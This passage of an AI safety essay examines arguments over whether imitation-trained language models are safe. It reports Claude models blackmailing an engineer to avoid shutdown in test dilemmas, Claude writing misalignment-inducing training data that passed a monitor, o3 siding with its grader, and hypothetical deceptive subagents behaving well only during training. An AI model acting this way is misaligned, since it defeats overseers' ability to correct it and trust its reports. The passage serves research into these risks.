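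A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with Cohen and Hutter's conclusion but not with this argument. The commenter pointed out that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so we can't learn from history how many people would do it if they could. The commenter would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, assuming they could get it and spend it. Another commenter replied that extra wealth matters less and less to people, and that they usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would behave the same way. The first commenter answered that people gain power gradually because they can't gain it quickly.

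The objection seems right about taking control, because an imitator learns from what people did in the situations they were in, and the records contain hardly anyone who could have taken control of the world and chose not to. The claim about extinction is more plausible, because even a tyrant usually wants family, followers and admirers to survive. But it doesn't rule out a permanent dictatorship, which would also be a catastrophe.

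Next-token training barely penalizes a small chance of a disaster that no person would cause, so accuracy on average isn't enough either. An imitator with a one-in-a-million chance of causing such a disaster at each step has a 63% chance of causing at least one in a million steps. An advanced learner might have no particular reason to make this mistake, and several of the opposing arguments are attempts to identify one.

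### A process that chooses what to think about

The oldest of the six comes from Yudkowsky's objection to oracles, that a system already needs goals to decide what to think about. *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) suggests why people overlook this. Someone who glances at a watch and says it's half past seven doesn't feel they are pursuing a goal, even though telling the time depended on their having bought the watch and learned, as a baby, to turn their head.

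Cohen and Hutter restate the objection for imitators. Predicting a person well sometimes depends on choosing which thoughts to think. The part of the system that makes these choices, which they call the subagent, aims to predict accurately. Control over humanity would help with most goals, so the subagent would try to get it.

They reply that the subagent could believe either a simple model, in which its choices affect only the computation that produces the prediction, or a more complicated one, in which they affect a computer on Earth and, through it, everything else. Both models fit all of its experience, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no visible effect on the outside world until it produces its output. The subagent's goal also ends with that output, so, they argue, it has no reason to take the complicated model seriously.

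The subagent needs to know a lot about Earth to predict people, and Earth includes the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter argue that this knowledge isn't enough for the subagent to compare its options. It would also have to know what would follow from actions it won't take, and a description of the actual Earth doesn't include that. The model therefore needs an extra rule that connects each possible action to the physical machine, and this rule makes the model longer.

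The complicated model would then matter very little. In a made-up example, it takes 20 more bits to describe than the simple one, so the subagent gives it about a millionth of the weight. Suppose the system now predicts the right word 60% of the time and would always be right if it controlled the world. The expected gain from seeking control is then at most 0.4 millionths of a correct prediction, and any effort spent on plotting takes effort away from prediction.

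This reply seems mostly right for a network that learns from a fixed collection of text. It is weaker for a system that keeps learning while its predictions affect the world. For example, a traffic forecast can send drivers onto a different road and so change the traffic that the system has to predict next. Such a system observes the effects of its outputs, and it will predict badly if it doesn't account for them. Yudkowsky originally had in mind a system even less like an ordinary imitator, a superintelligence that improves its own code.

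### Hostile reasoners inside a hypothesis

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* summarizes Christiano's 2016 argument about the ideal predictor that considers every computer program. In the argument, many of those programs simulate whole universes, some of which contain beings with preferences, and these beings would try to influence the predictor and succeed. The help-seeking imitator needs so many queries in the worst case because of hypotheses like these.

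Christiano retold the argument in the discussion of Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), with humanity's descendants as the hostile reasoners. They spread through the universe, discover that their physics amounts to a tiny program, and take this as a hint that they may exist only inside the calculations of someone's predictor. They decide to put a little effort into influencing it. Even if the probability that they do so is 1%, this penalizes their hypothesis by only 7 bits. They work out which predictors people would use for important decisions and what data those predictors would receive. Then they write out the same data somewhere in their own universe, perhaps as a pattern of star-sized clumps of matter, hoping that it forms the program's output, and at a moment that suits them they write something false instead.

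A straightforward hypothesis has to specify the laws of physics and then where in the universe the data come from. The location of a camera on Earth is hard to specify in the language of physics. Christiano thought a civilization could do better by writing its data in places that are easier to specify, and by copying only data that matter to somebody's decisions.

Cohen objected that the beings couldn't know which feature of their universe the program outputs. His example has 3⁸⁰ possible output rules, so picking the right one at random carries a penalty of about 127 bits, and intelligence doesn't help with guessing among equally likely options. Christiano answered that the beings could ignore most of the rules, because nobody could control what those rules output, and could cover many of the others at once.

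Cohen and Hutter's main reply, in 2025, was that the hostile hypothesis has a simpler rival. The hostile hypothesis is that intelligent beings are broadcasting data from a random world that is important and exploitable, while the rival is that the data simply come from such a world. The rival has the same advantage of concentrating on important worlds, but it includes nobody who might lie. They add that if the hostile hypothesis were simpler, people should believe something similar about their own lives.

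The answer depends mainly on whether "important and exploitable" takes fewer bits to describe directly or to obtain by simulating beings who work it out. Suppose a direct description takes 50 bits, while specifying the beings' physics, their choice to take part and their method of output takes 70. The harmless hypothesis then has about a million times as much weight as the hostile one. If the figures are reversed, the hostile hypothesis has that advantage. Nobody has calculated either figure, and Cohen and Hutter mostly argue that the beings' scheme looks impractical and abstract.

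*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a reassessment by a former sceptic, finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but lists many obstacles. The beings' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and offer enormous computing power, and its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes. The former sceptic guesses that the ideal predictor isn't hostile in practice. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* adds that no program can compute the ideal predictor's starting weights, so it isn't clear how beings inside a program would find out who is using them.

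A trained network has far less computing power than this story requires, since it can't simulate a civilization that thinks for billions of years. It can't simulate our own universe exactly either, so it has to use approximations to predict people. Christiano's argument gives little reason to think those approximations contain hostile planners. According to Cohen and Hutter, he thinks only that the argument may be correct for the advanced systems that people will end up building.

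### Planning without the human limits

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger raises a worry that doesn't depend on other universes. People plan, so a good imitator should learn something like a planning process, but probably not exactly the right one. A person might plan only a limited number of steps ahead, or might have a limit on how much any outcome matters to her. An imitator could learn to plan without learning these limits. Krueger was very unsure how much this mattered. He noted that mistakes in imitation may be fairly harmless, and that developers could choose kinds of models that are less able to plan.

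Cohen and Hutter doubt that a system could be clever enough to take over the world but unable to tell human plans from optimal ones. A predictor has to explain all of its data, and no person, however careful, has ever planned to take over the world first just to be sure of reaching some other goal. They expect an advanced learner to find a slightly different model if it would fit the data better. They also see no reason for a learner to model most behaviour as human but switch to optimal planning in a few special contexts.

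Cohen had made much the same argument to Krueger in 2019. He said an ideal predictor would immediately discard any hypothesis in which people plan with superhuman skill, because their recorded actions don't include taking over the world. Krueger called this a very good argument, but said he was imagining a neural network instead of an ideal predictor. He thought networks might learn through a series of sudden insights. A network could discover planning in one step and only later learn the limits and shortcuts of human planning, and it might be dangerous in between.

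That interval should do little harm in ordinary training on recorded text, because the network's output is only scored and nobody acts on it. It becomes dangerous if someone deploys a half-trained model, or if the model has a reason to hide what it has learned. Another part of Krueger's worry seems harder to answer. Cohen's reply assumes that an unlimited planner's behaviour would have been recognisable in the data. But an unlimited planner with a person's abilities and an ordinary person's means might also go to work, save money and stay on good terms with the neighbours. Records of people who had no chance of taking over the world therefore can't easily show which of them would have tried if they could. The forum reader found the same gap in the simple argument.

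### A model that continues a story

The fourth argument comes from Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), in which an AI system reads an old web page about an evil AI named Clippy. The system notices that Clippy's circumstances match its own and assigns a probability of 0.001% to being Clippy. It begins to act a little as Clippy would, takes this as further evidence that it is Clippy, and soon breaks into another computer and copies itself there.

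In Cohen and Hutter's version, an imitator comes to believe that its recent actions belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and continues the story. They reply that an imitator has no reason to believe this by default, since its data come from people on Earth. Somebody could deliberately induce the belief by starting such a story. But the human writer it imitates doesn't know how to take over the world, so the story would describe a takeover without a workable plan.

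Their version leaves out that Branwen's fictional system also trains on rewards, and calculates that if it were Clippy it could seize its own reward signal and collect an astronomical amount. This matters because a system that maximizes expected reward will act on a 1-in-100,000 chance every time if the payoff is more than 100,000 times what it would otherwise get. A pure imitator with the same belief would act like Clippy only about once in 100,000 times.

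The feedback in the story could still affect an imitator, because its earlier output becomes part of its input. Suppose it writes a sentence that Clippy would write half the time and an ordinary assistant once in 10,000 times. The probability that the text is about Clippy rises from 0.001% to about 5%. After a second such sentence, it is over 99%. This is a form of compounding error, in which a single slip changes what kind of text the imitator appears to be continuing.

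Cohen and Hutter's point about the writer's ability is a good answer to the fear of extinction, but it doesn't help much with smaller harms. A novelist can't write a working plan for world conquest but can easily write a threatening e-mail. If a model imitating the novelist wrote that e-mail and had an account to send it from, it would work just as well outside the novel.

### What training text does to a model's character

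Anthropic has found something close to this in its own models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down when researchers placed them in invented dilemmas. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in safety training, which then consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. They think that in situations this training didn't cover, the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted like the AI characters in the fiction it was trained on. In one test, the model behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

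To test the idea further, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of new stories in which an AI behaves well. The stories were plainly fictional, and the researchers didn't write them to address blackmail or the other situations tested. They then trained the model on general conversations to act as an assistant. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories. With a larger set that also included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

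Both stages of the story experiment were supervised training on text, so the results are directly relevant to imitators. They support the step in the story argument that Cohen and Hutter thought unlikely to occur by default, since nobody had asked these models to continue a story about a dangerous AI. However, the test scenarios were dramatic, and the researchers had designed them to elicit bad behavior. The imitation may even have been accurate in a sense, because people do write stories in which a cornered AI resorts to blackmail, and an accurate imitator of those writers would write them too. Cohen and Hutter's simple argument compares the imitator's actions with what people do, but people also write characters who do many things they would never do themselves.

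Kutasov and colleagues also found evidence that what a model learns from a demonstration depends on more than the action shown, which complicates attempts to make models safe with good demonstrations. When they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests, its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples took much the same actions but also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A small set of conversations in which the assistant advised users on their own dilemmas worked as well as a set 28 times larger that resembled the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment.

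Text can also make a model worse without looking dangerous. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers asked Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned. The data had to pass a monitor like those Anthropic uses to screen real training data, and Claude could practise against the monitor. With enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

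Balcells Obeso and colleagues built on earlier findings that training a model on a narrow set of examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave much more broadly. In one case the examples were biographical facts that each looked innocent. These experiments undermine the assumption that a model which copies harmless text will itself be harmless. But Claude was searching for text with this effect, so its success doesn't show that ordinary novels have it. A small model may also generalize in ways that the advanced imitator in Cohen and Hutter's argument would not.

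Common remedies for the broader misbehaviour may only appear to work. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after these remedies, the misbehaviour can still occur when the context contains certain triggers. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a research digest, mixing in harmless data, training further on good answers and inoculation prompting each eliminated the misbehaviour on the standard test. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts tell the model to behave badly so that it won't learn to do so unasked. With all three remedies, the misbehaviour came back when a prompt resembled the original bad training data.

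### A planner inside the predictor

Yudkowsky made the fifth argument in a short 2023 Twitter post, which Cohen and Hutter quote in their references. He pointed out that a system able to simulate a person doing mathematics, or planning how to reach a goal, must contain the ability to do those things. Cohen and Hutter add that the planning part would discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its goals, and would then control them.

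They object first that the system needs only the kind of planning that people do, which is fairly good but a bit lazy. A planner that would use every resource within reach wouldn't help it predict people. They also argue that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. The planning part might work out how to get computers manufactured by sending certain e-mails and paying from a certain bank account, but no computers get made unless something sends the e-mails. Inside a predictor, the plan is only a set of numbers in memory that helps forecast what a person would type.

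The second objection is weaker for current systems, because many of them connect a language model's output to e-mail, a web browser or a command line, so the plan does get carried out. It should still be the kind of plan a human would make, so the first objection still applies, and the danger depends on whose aims the model is imitating. As quoted, Yudkowsky claims only that the ability must be there, and Cohen and Hutter don't refute that. The ability matters because later training could strengthen it and direct it at something else.

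### Good behaviour only during training

The last argument concerns the deceptive model that also worried Hubinger about amplification. Hubinger and four colleagues described a version in 2019 in which a network contains a subagent with its own long-term goals. The subagent imitates people well so that training won't change it, and waits until developers deploy it.

Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 examples involve systems that learn from rewards, and that Hubinger's paper claims only that this could happen. Their first reply, which resembles their answer to Yudkowsky's 2008 argument, is that an imitator's subagent need not believe in a world that lasts beyond the network's next adjustment, because everything that shaped it concerned a single prediction. It also doesn't need a concept of itself, since current planning programs work without one.

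Their second reply is more original. A deceptive network must contain a part that works out what a person would do, which they call the subimitator. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to approve the subimitator's answer. Since it should always approve, a part that approves automatically would work just as well. Training should therefore gradually remove the subagent or repurpose its parameters to improve the predictions. The subagent can't prevent this by choosing its actions carefully, because approving is the only choice that keeps the imitation good.

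They compare the case where one set of parameters does both jobs to a network that learns to recognize the subject of a picture and the artist in a recording. If developers stop training it on recordings, it gradually gets worse at recognizing artists as its parameters adapt to pictures. They admit that their argument depends on the design of the network and isn't decisive.

It is unclear how quickly this would happen. If the subagent's approval works as a gate that lets through a fraction g of the subimitator's answer, and the network computes g with a standard S-shaped function, then training puts pressure on the gate's input in proportion to g(1 − g). This is 0.25 when the gate is half open and about 0.0001 when g is 0.9999, so a subagent that always approves firmly faces roughly 2,500 times less pressure. However, developers often shrink all of a network's parameters slightly at each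 step, which would erode an unused part anyway.

*Conditional misalignment* found that further training on good examples didn't remove bad behaviour that appeared only in certain contexts, even though the behaviour was no use for imitating those examples. Training may therefore be slow or unreliable at removing behaviour just because it is unused. But the bad behaviour came from earlier training on bad examples, so the result doesn't suggest that a scheming subagent would arise by itself. Cohen and Hutter's doubts about how an imitator would come to have such a subagent seem stronger than their case that training would remove it.

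### Models that also train on reward

Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitators. They think systems trained to be as competent as possible over the long term are much more dangerous, and they want regulators to restrict those systems without burdening imitators. Today's assistants learn from both imitation and reward, so they belong to neither group.

Several of the rebuttals are weaker at that point. When a model is rewarded for finishing long tasks, its training includes evidence that its actions change things outside its own computation, so the simple world model that kept the subagent harmless no longer fits. Its training also doesn't penalize it for planning better than a person, as long as the plan earns more reward. The 2019 argument about deception was already about systems of this kind, and the calculation that drives Branwen's fictional AI becomes possible. Such a model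 may still have many human habits from imitation, but later versions of o3 had already moved towards pleasing their grader as reward training went on.

The evidence is mixed on whether good training text can protect a model through this stage. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements from their stories and documents lasted through later reward training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on artificial documents does not prevent the broader misalignment that can follow when a model learns to cheat for reward. They may both be right if the improvements last through ordinary reward training but not through training that rewards bad behaviour.

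This also complicates the advice to regulators. A base model might deserve the lighter treatment that Cohen and Hutter recommend, but anyone with a copy and enough computing power can then train it with rewards. A rule that exempts imitators would have to cover what people do with them afterwards.

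## How the simulator category differs from imitation of a demonstrator

Cohen and Hutter argue for imitation by comparing what a system does with what people do, but it is often unclear which person a base model should be compared with. Janus addressed this problem in *Simulators*, the September 2022 post that proposed a separate category for language models. Behaviour cloning was the last of the existing categories that janus considered for GPT and judged inadequate.

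In *Simulators*, janus agreed that GPT is behaviour cloning and treated Christiano's "mimicry" as another word for the same thing. An early outline of the post called this description "Technically true, but…". Janus objected that both terms suggest copying one agent, whereas GPT copies "the behavior of a universe", which contains countless agents and many things that aren't agents. The disagreement was about what people will expect from a system if they call it an imitator, not about the mathematics of next-token training.

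### No single author to copy

In the imitation proposals, somebody chooses the demonstrator. Christiano's copycat imitates its user, Cohen's plan relies on a household of well-meaning people, and the people in HCH are ones the developers trust and can instruct. A base model learns from text written by careful people, cruel people and people pretending to be somebody else, and from text such as server logs, where nobody decides what comes next. Christiano's argument that the copycat does nothing "you" wouldn't do doesn't apply to a base model, because it has no single demonstrator for "you" to refer to.

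A language model adds every token it writes to its own prompt, so each token helps determine who seems to be writing the next one. A page that opens as a doctor's letter may turn out, ten lines later, to be a letter in a detective novel, and the model then continues the novel. This makes it a poor fit to describe the model as imitating many people, with the prompt picking one of them. Janus considered a similar description of GPT. Cohen's numbered households do work this way, because the operator decides which household answers.

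The difference comes from the data as much as from the training method. The same network trained only on one commuter's driving would be an ordinary imitator. Janus asked whether a simulator trained only on the behaviour of a reward-maximizing agent would differ fundamentally from a system trained on the reward, and left the question open.

### Behaviour that depends on the prompt

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change how well a model does a task. Janus cited a prompt written as Python code that increased GPT-3's accuracy at sorting lists by 400%, and a change in the order of a prompt's examples that increased accuracy on a benchmark by up to 30%. A test therefore measures what the model does with one prompt, and janus thought it unlikely that anyone had found the best prompt for any given task.

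In amplification, the model M was supposed to answer every sub-question as the same trusted person would. If developers used a base model as M, it might answer a carelessly worded sub-question as a careless person would. A real person's answers also vary with the wording, but people who know her can predict much of that variation.

### The model and its characters

Janus calls the characters and processes that a simulator generates *simulacra*, and compares the simulator to the laws of physics. Those laws govern both a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, but the exam only tests the students. In the same way, janus thought, questions about whether GPT knows or wants something are often really about a simulacrum.

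The distinction is easiest to see in fiction, where a model can write two characters with opposite aims in the same scene. It may also make an ambitious villain fail, because such villains often fail in stories, so its predictions needn't further the aims of the character it simulates. Janus generalizes this in the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a predictor can simulate agents with any aims and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power.

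Janus distinguishes a simulator from the characters it produces. The copycat has no such separation between the system and the agent, and neither does a copy in HCH. Most of the arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer are also about a planner that controls the whole imitator. Janus's distinction suggests another source of danger, a character that lasts for a few pages and doesn't control the network. Such a character can still do damage if its output is sent to a bank or an e-mail server.

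Janus was more reassuring about the simulator itself. Predictive training scores each prediction against existing text. The model's own output never changes that text, so the model isn't rewarded for making later text easier to predict or for influencing anything else. *janus simulators* contrasts GPT with a person who, asked to predict a text as accurately as possible, might call a librarian.

Adversarial imitation lacks this protection because its generator controls what it produces and can avoid whatever it does badly. Janus's example is a network that draws anime characters in poses that hide their hands, because hands are hard to draw convincingly. A text generator trained this way might steer conversations away from topics that would expose it, and janus was willing to call such a system an agent that wants to role-play accurately. Christiano's meeting-halfway scheme belongs with these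 systems, although Arthur can't avoid the task itself without being detected.

### People and situations that never existed

Most user prompts appear nowhere in the training text. Words can combine in far more ways than anyone has tried, and a model that has learned how they combine can continue new text, such as a letter from a Victorian lighthouse keeper about his broken wireless headphones. Janus thought the phrase "behaviour cloning" hid this ability, and that calling the ability "interpolation" would only gloss over it.

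The contrast with ordinary imitation seems overstated here, since any imitator has to handle situations that aren't in its recordings. The commuter, for example, never sees exactly the same road twice. The difference is that an invented character has no demonstrator who can say what the right answer would have been. If the commuter's car meets fog for the first time, engineers can ask her what she would do, but they can't ask the lighthouse keeper. DAgger and the help-seeking imitator both depend on a demonstrator who can answer in new situations. The formal result behind Cohen's household plan also assumes that new observations arise in the same way as the recorded ones, which isn't true when users make up situations on purpose.

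### The text is the simulated world

Some readers of the post mistakenly took "simulator" to mean that GPT contains a model of the physical Earth and runs it forward to predict what somebody will type. A commenter explained that the simulation is the sampling of text. Its "world" is the text so far, and the model supplies the rule for adding each token. This implies very little about how the network computes the probabilities for each token. Janus later said that the post mostly makes "obvious and uncontroversial" points, which fits this modest reading.

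One critic replied that nearly anything that works in steps would then be a simulator, including AlphaZero, which searches through possible games move by move. The commenter answered that a model trained to predict can be set up in many ways through its input. Given the opening of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, AlphaZero won't continue in Carlsen's style, because its training rewards good moves rather than the moves Carlsen would make. This seems a fair answer, although it defines "simulator" by what people can do with a model rather than by how the model works.

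The same critic also doubted that a network's inner workings resemble what it imitates. An actor who plays a general may read about the period, think as herself about what the scene needs, and then put the result into the general's words. A network might produce its characters just as indirectly. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) claims that a text predictor will simulate the causes of the text if training optimizes it strongly enough. For a recorded conversation, these causes would include the speakers' thoughts. This is a much stronger claim than janus needs. The paper offers examples of what such simulation would mean but no evidence that it happens, and Yudkowsky's argument that GPTs are predictors and not imitators gives some reason to doubt it.

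### The Decision Transformer dispute

Janus also rejected the assumption that an imitator can't outdo its demonstrators, citing mainly the Decision Transformer, a system published in 2021. It learns from recorded runs in which each action is labelled with the total reward collected from that point on. An operator then enters a high reward, and the system predicts what an agent that earned that much would do next. According to janus, it achieved state-of-the-art results even though it had learned from random behaviour.

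The Decision Transformer's designers had used purely random data only in a toy problem about finding short paths through a network. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) tested random data on harder tasks, where the Decision Transformer reached only 4% of the performance it reached with data that included an expert's runs. One of the *RvS* researchers corrected janus in the discussion, and janus thanked the commenter and promised to correct the post.

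The 4% comes from scores averaged over three simulated robots that learn to run or hop. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert.

| Source of the recorded runs | Plain cloning | Cloning the best 10% of runs | Decision Transformer | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 10.1 |
| A system's practice runs, good and bad | 26.9 | 59.7 | 62.0 | 77.1 |
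| A moderately skilled system | 56.9 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 74.8 |
| The moderate system and an expert | 71.7 | 104.3 | 100.8 | 104.3 |

No method did well with random data, where asking for a high reward scored only one point above plain cloning. With the practice runs, asking for a high reward raised the score from 26.9 to 62.0. Most of that improvement came from choosing which runs to copy, since cloning only the best tenth scored 59.7.

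Emmons and colleagues saw the same thing in a simpler system of their own, trained on moderate and expert runs of a walking robot. Whatever score they requested, the system behaved like one of the two demonstrators and never like something in between. When they requested a score of 100, it scored about 70, and when they requested 110, it scored about 105.

Some of their other results fit janus's view better. In a set of mazes where doing well meant combining parts of different runs, they gave their system a destination instead of a reward. It averaged 53.5, against 16.7 for plain cloning and 41.4 for cloning only the successful runs. So a copying system can sometimes get more from its data than the best demonstrations contain, though the Decision Transformer scored only 19.8. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still warns that this kind of training may fall short if the data lack high-scoring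 behaviour or success depends on combining fragments.

Asking for success can even lead to the wrong action. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a game in which a player lays down three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best plan. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

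Suppose a model is trained on people who play at random and is then asked how a winner begins. Random players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they usually fail to play the other two diamonds, while those who start with a heart win half the time. Two thirds of winners therefore started with a heart, and the model correctly predicts this by starting with a heart two thirds of the time. But if it started with a diamond and the operator kept asking for a win, it would play the other two diamonds every time. In effect, it chooses its first card as if a random player were going to finish the game.

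### When an imitator treats its own guess as knowledge

Janus left open what happens when a text omits something that influenced how it continued. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues had already worked out one consequence in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). In an example adapted from theirs, one of two doors hides a prize and the other hides a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that door. A camera records which door she opens and what she finds, but not how she knew. Over many rounds, it records her opening the left and right doors about equally often and finding a prize every time.

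An imitator trained on these recordings gives each door a probability of 50%, which is sensible for a system that doesn't know where the prize is. It then picks a door at random, say the left one, adds this choice to its record of events, and predicts what comes next. By Bayes' rule,

P(prize on left | expert opens left) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The imitator now predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is still ½. The formula is correct for the expert, whose choice is evidence of what she knows, but the imitator chose using a random number, so its choice is no evidence about the doors. To get the right answer, the imitator has to leave its own action out of the evidence, which keeps the probability at ½, and learn only from what it finds behind the door.

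The mistake can reinforce itself over a series of choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. This loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with machine 1, to a third. But the imitator also treats its own choice as evidence, as if the expert had made it, and the expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 when it is the best as when machine 1 is. The odds are therefore multiplied by 6 × ⅓ = 2, so losing on machine 3 doubles the odds in its favour.

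In two of three sample runs, an imitator that counted its own choices as evidence settled on a bad machine, and in one of those two it played that machine in 19 of 20 rounds. In three more runs, the imitator didn't count its own choices as evidence, and it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of each run.

### What this means for the copycat

Christiano accepted that a user may see or remember things that her AI system can't, and he treated this as extra uncertainty in the system's predictions. That is right for a single action, but over several actions the uncertainty can vanish without the system learning anything.

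Suppose the user remembers that a water pipe runs behind one half of a wall. She marks a spot on the other half and drills there. A robot that copies her can't detect the pipe, so it marks one half at random. It then drills without hesitating, because in the recordings a mark always came just before the drilling. Half the time it hits the pipe. The robot has predicted her at every step as well as its sensors allow, but she would never drill into a wall without knowing where the pipe was. This is a more serious problem for the copycat than the blocks example, since it doesn't depend on the robot being clumsy. Ortega and colleagues point out that neither more data nor a more powerful imitator would remove the error.

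The remedy is to infer the hidden fact only from actions the demonstrator chose. The help-seeking imitator Cohen designed with Hutter and Nanda already does this, because it updates its weights only after a query. At the two doors, it might have one hypothesis in which she opens the left door this time and another in which she opens the right. If both are in the top set, the lowest probability for each door is zero, so the imitator is certain to ask her. It then learns from her choice where the prize is.

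This works if each hidden possibility has its own hypothesis. A single hypothesis, that she marks one half of the wall or the other and then drills, would also fit all the recordings, and an imitator that relied on it would still hit the pipe. The theorems' fairness condition excludes that case, since a user who took over halfway would surely check a mark she hadn't made.

Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train a network to do the same. The imitator acts, and the expert shows what she would have done. Training makes the expert's action more probable, but the run continues from the imitator's action. This procedure resembles DAgger but has a different purpose. DAgger becomes less useful as the imitator gets better at predicting the demonstrator, whereas these corrections are needed even if the predictions are perfect.

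Recordings alone generally can't replace the expert. If the imitator opens a different door from the one the expert opened, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Engineers can't simply switch to a recording that starts with the other door, because the prize was in a different place when that recording was made.

### The same error in language models

People write using knowledge that isn't on the page. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model prompted to name the author of a research paper. The model lacks this information, so it outputs a guess, "Maxwell". It then predicts the next words from a text that names Maxwell as the author. In the training data, people who named an author usually had a reason to believe it, so the model may go on to generate text that defends the guess as if it were a fact.

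Ortega and colleagues expect this to have only a small effect when the rest of the text makes the missing information fairly obvious, and a large one when the text leaves it ambiguous. They also warn that if a model is later trained on its own output, that output will confirm its mistakes.

Douglas and colleagues, however, found that training a model on its own output can fix the problem if the data include what really happened next. With the two doors, half of the imitator's own attempts end with a frog, so after retraining it predicts a prize only half the time. Retraining also helps in the card game, where the model's chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5 if engineers keep retraining it on its own games and asking it for a win. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to the best policy in the limit, and their small experiments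 with Decision Transformers matched the theory.

They suggest this may be one reason training assistants on their own output makes them more capable. Their experiments used simple games with clear scores, so this is still a guess about language models. This fix also gives up some of the imitation, because the retrained model learns how its own actions turn out and no longer needs the expert.

### Whether trained assistants are still simulators

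Janus argued that a predictor has no incentive to influence anything because its training never scores the results of its own output. Reward training does score those results, so this reassurance no longer applies. Bereska and Gavves described reward training as creating an agent on top of GPT, and didn't count GPT-4 as a GPT model in the original sense. Janus told a reader that working out how such training changes simulators was a very high priority.

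Alternatively, reward training may leave the simulator in place and just make one character far more likely than the rest. The assistant would then be a simulacrum, and the right prompt could still bring out others. Participants in an online discussion after the release of Anthropic's Claude 4 models in 2025 agreed that the two possibilities can be hard to tell apart. One of them suggested that goals should provide a measurable difference, because a simulator will typically produce many characters with independent goals, whereas an agent will typically have a single coherent goal.

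Several results from 2025 and 2026 are relevant here, although the researchers were studying other questions. Kutasov and colleagues found that a Claude model behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as one would expect if training had improved a character and not everything the model can generate. On the other hand, when Peng and colleagues gave language models hundreds of a person's answers and had them play that person, the results stayed closer to the model's usual answers than to the person's, whereas a good simulator should have moved further toward the person's.

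The strongest evidence for a single goal is probably the finding by Højmark and colleagues that later versions of o3 sided more with their grader across many sets of coding tasks. This may be a character who wants to please graders, as a defender of the simulator view could argue, but a character that has the same aim under nearly every prompt is as dangerous as an agent with that aim. The simulator description is more useful where behaviour still changes with the prompt, because developers can infer from it that a model that passed its tests as one character may fail them as another.

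## Whether predicting people limits a model to human ability

Most of the imitation proposals assumed that a copy is about as able as the person it copies, which is why Cohen wanted many fast copies and Christiano wanted to add AI assistants. One forum commenter recalled skilled engineers at Google making the same assumption about language models. They said that even huge networks must stop at human-level intelligence because the internet itself is human-level. If they are right, a model that only predicts people can do little that people can't, which would make it less useful but also less dangerous.

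### Text that is easier to write than to predict

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that next-token prediction does not limit a model to human ability. One of his examples is a web page that lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes.

Suppose someone picks two primes at random from the 21 that have two digits, say 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8633, 89, 97". A model that reads from left to right sees 8633 first and has to predict the primes. If it ignores the product, it can only give each of the 21 primes an equal chance of coming next, for a loss of ln 21, or about 3.0 nats, on the first prime. If it can factor 8633, only 89 and 97 are left, and that loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. It can then find the second prime by division. With primes of 300 digits, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but no published method for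 ordinary computers could recover them from the product in any practical time. A model that could factor such products would have a lower loss, so training favours that ability even though the writer didn't need it to produce the text.

Another example uses a hash, a short code that a computer can easily calculate from a text but can't practically turn back into the text. If a page gives each hash before its text, a perfect predictor has to work out the text from the hash. An adversarial imitator can make up a text, calculate its hash and print the hash first. Yudkowsky concluded that predictors have a much harder task than adversarial imitators. Christiano replied that the imitator's task is even harder than the predictor's if it has to complete a given text convincingly, because it then can't choose the hash.

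Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to write. A paper's results section reports what researchers learned by running an experiment, but the model has to predict the results without running it. A person may spend an hour on a rap verse that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. The model also has to predict which mistakes people will make, much as an actress who isn't forgetful has to guess what a forgetful character would forget.

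Yudkowsky called it a "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs train on a harder task than being a human. He said it would be surprising if they ended up thinking like people, and concluded that they are predictors, not imitators or simulators.

### How much of the task a model learns

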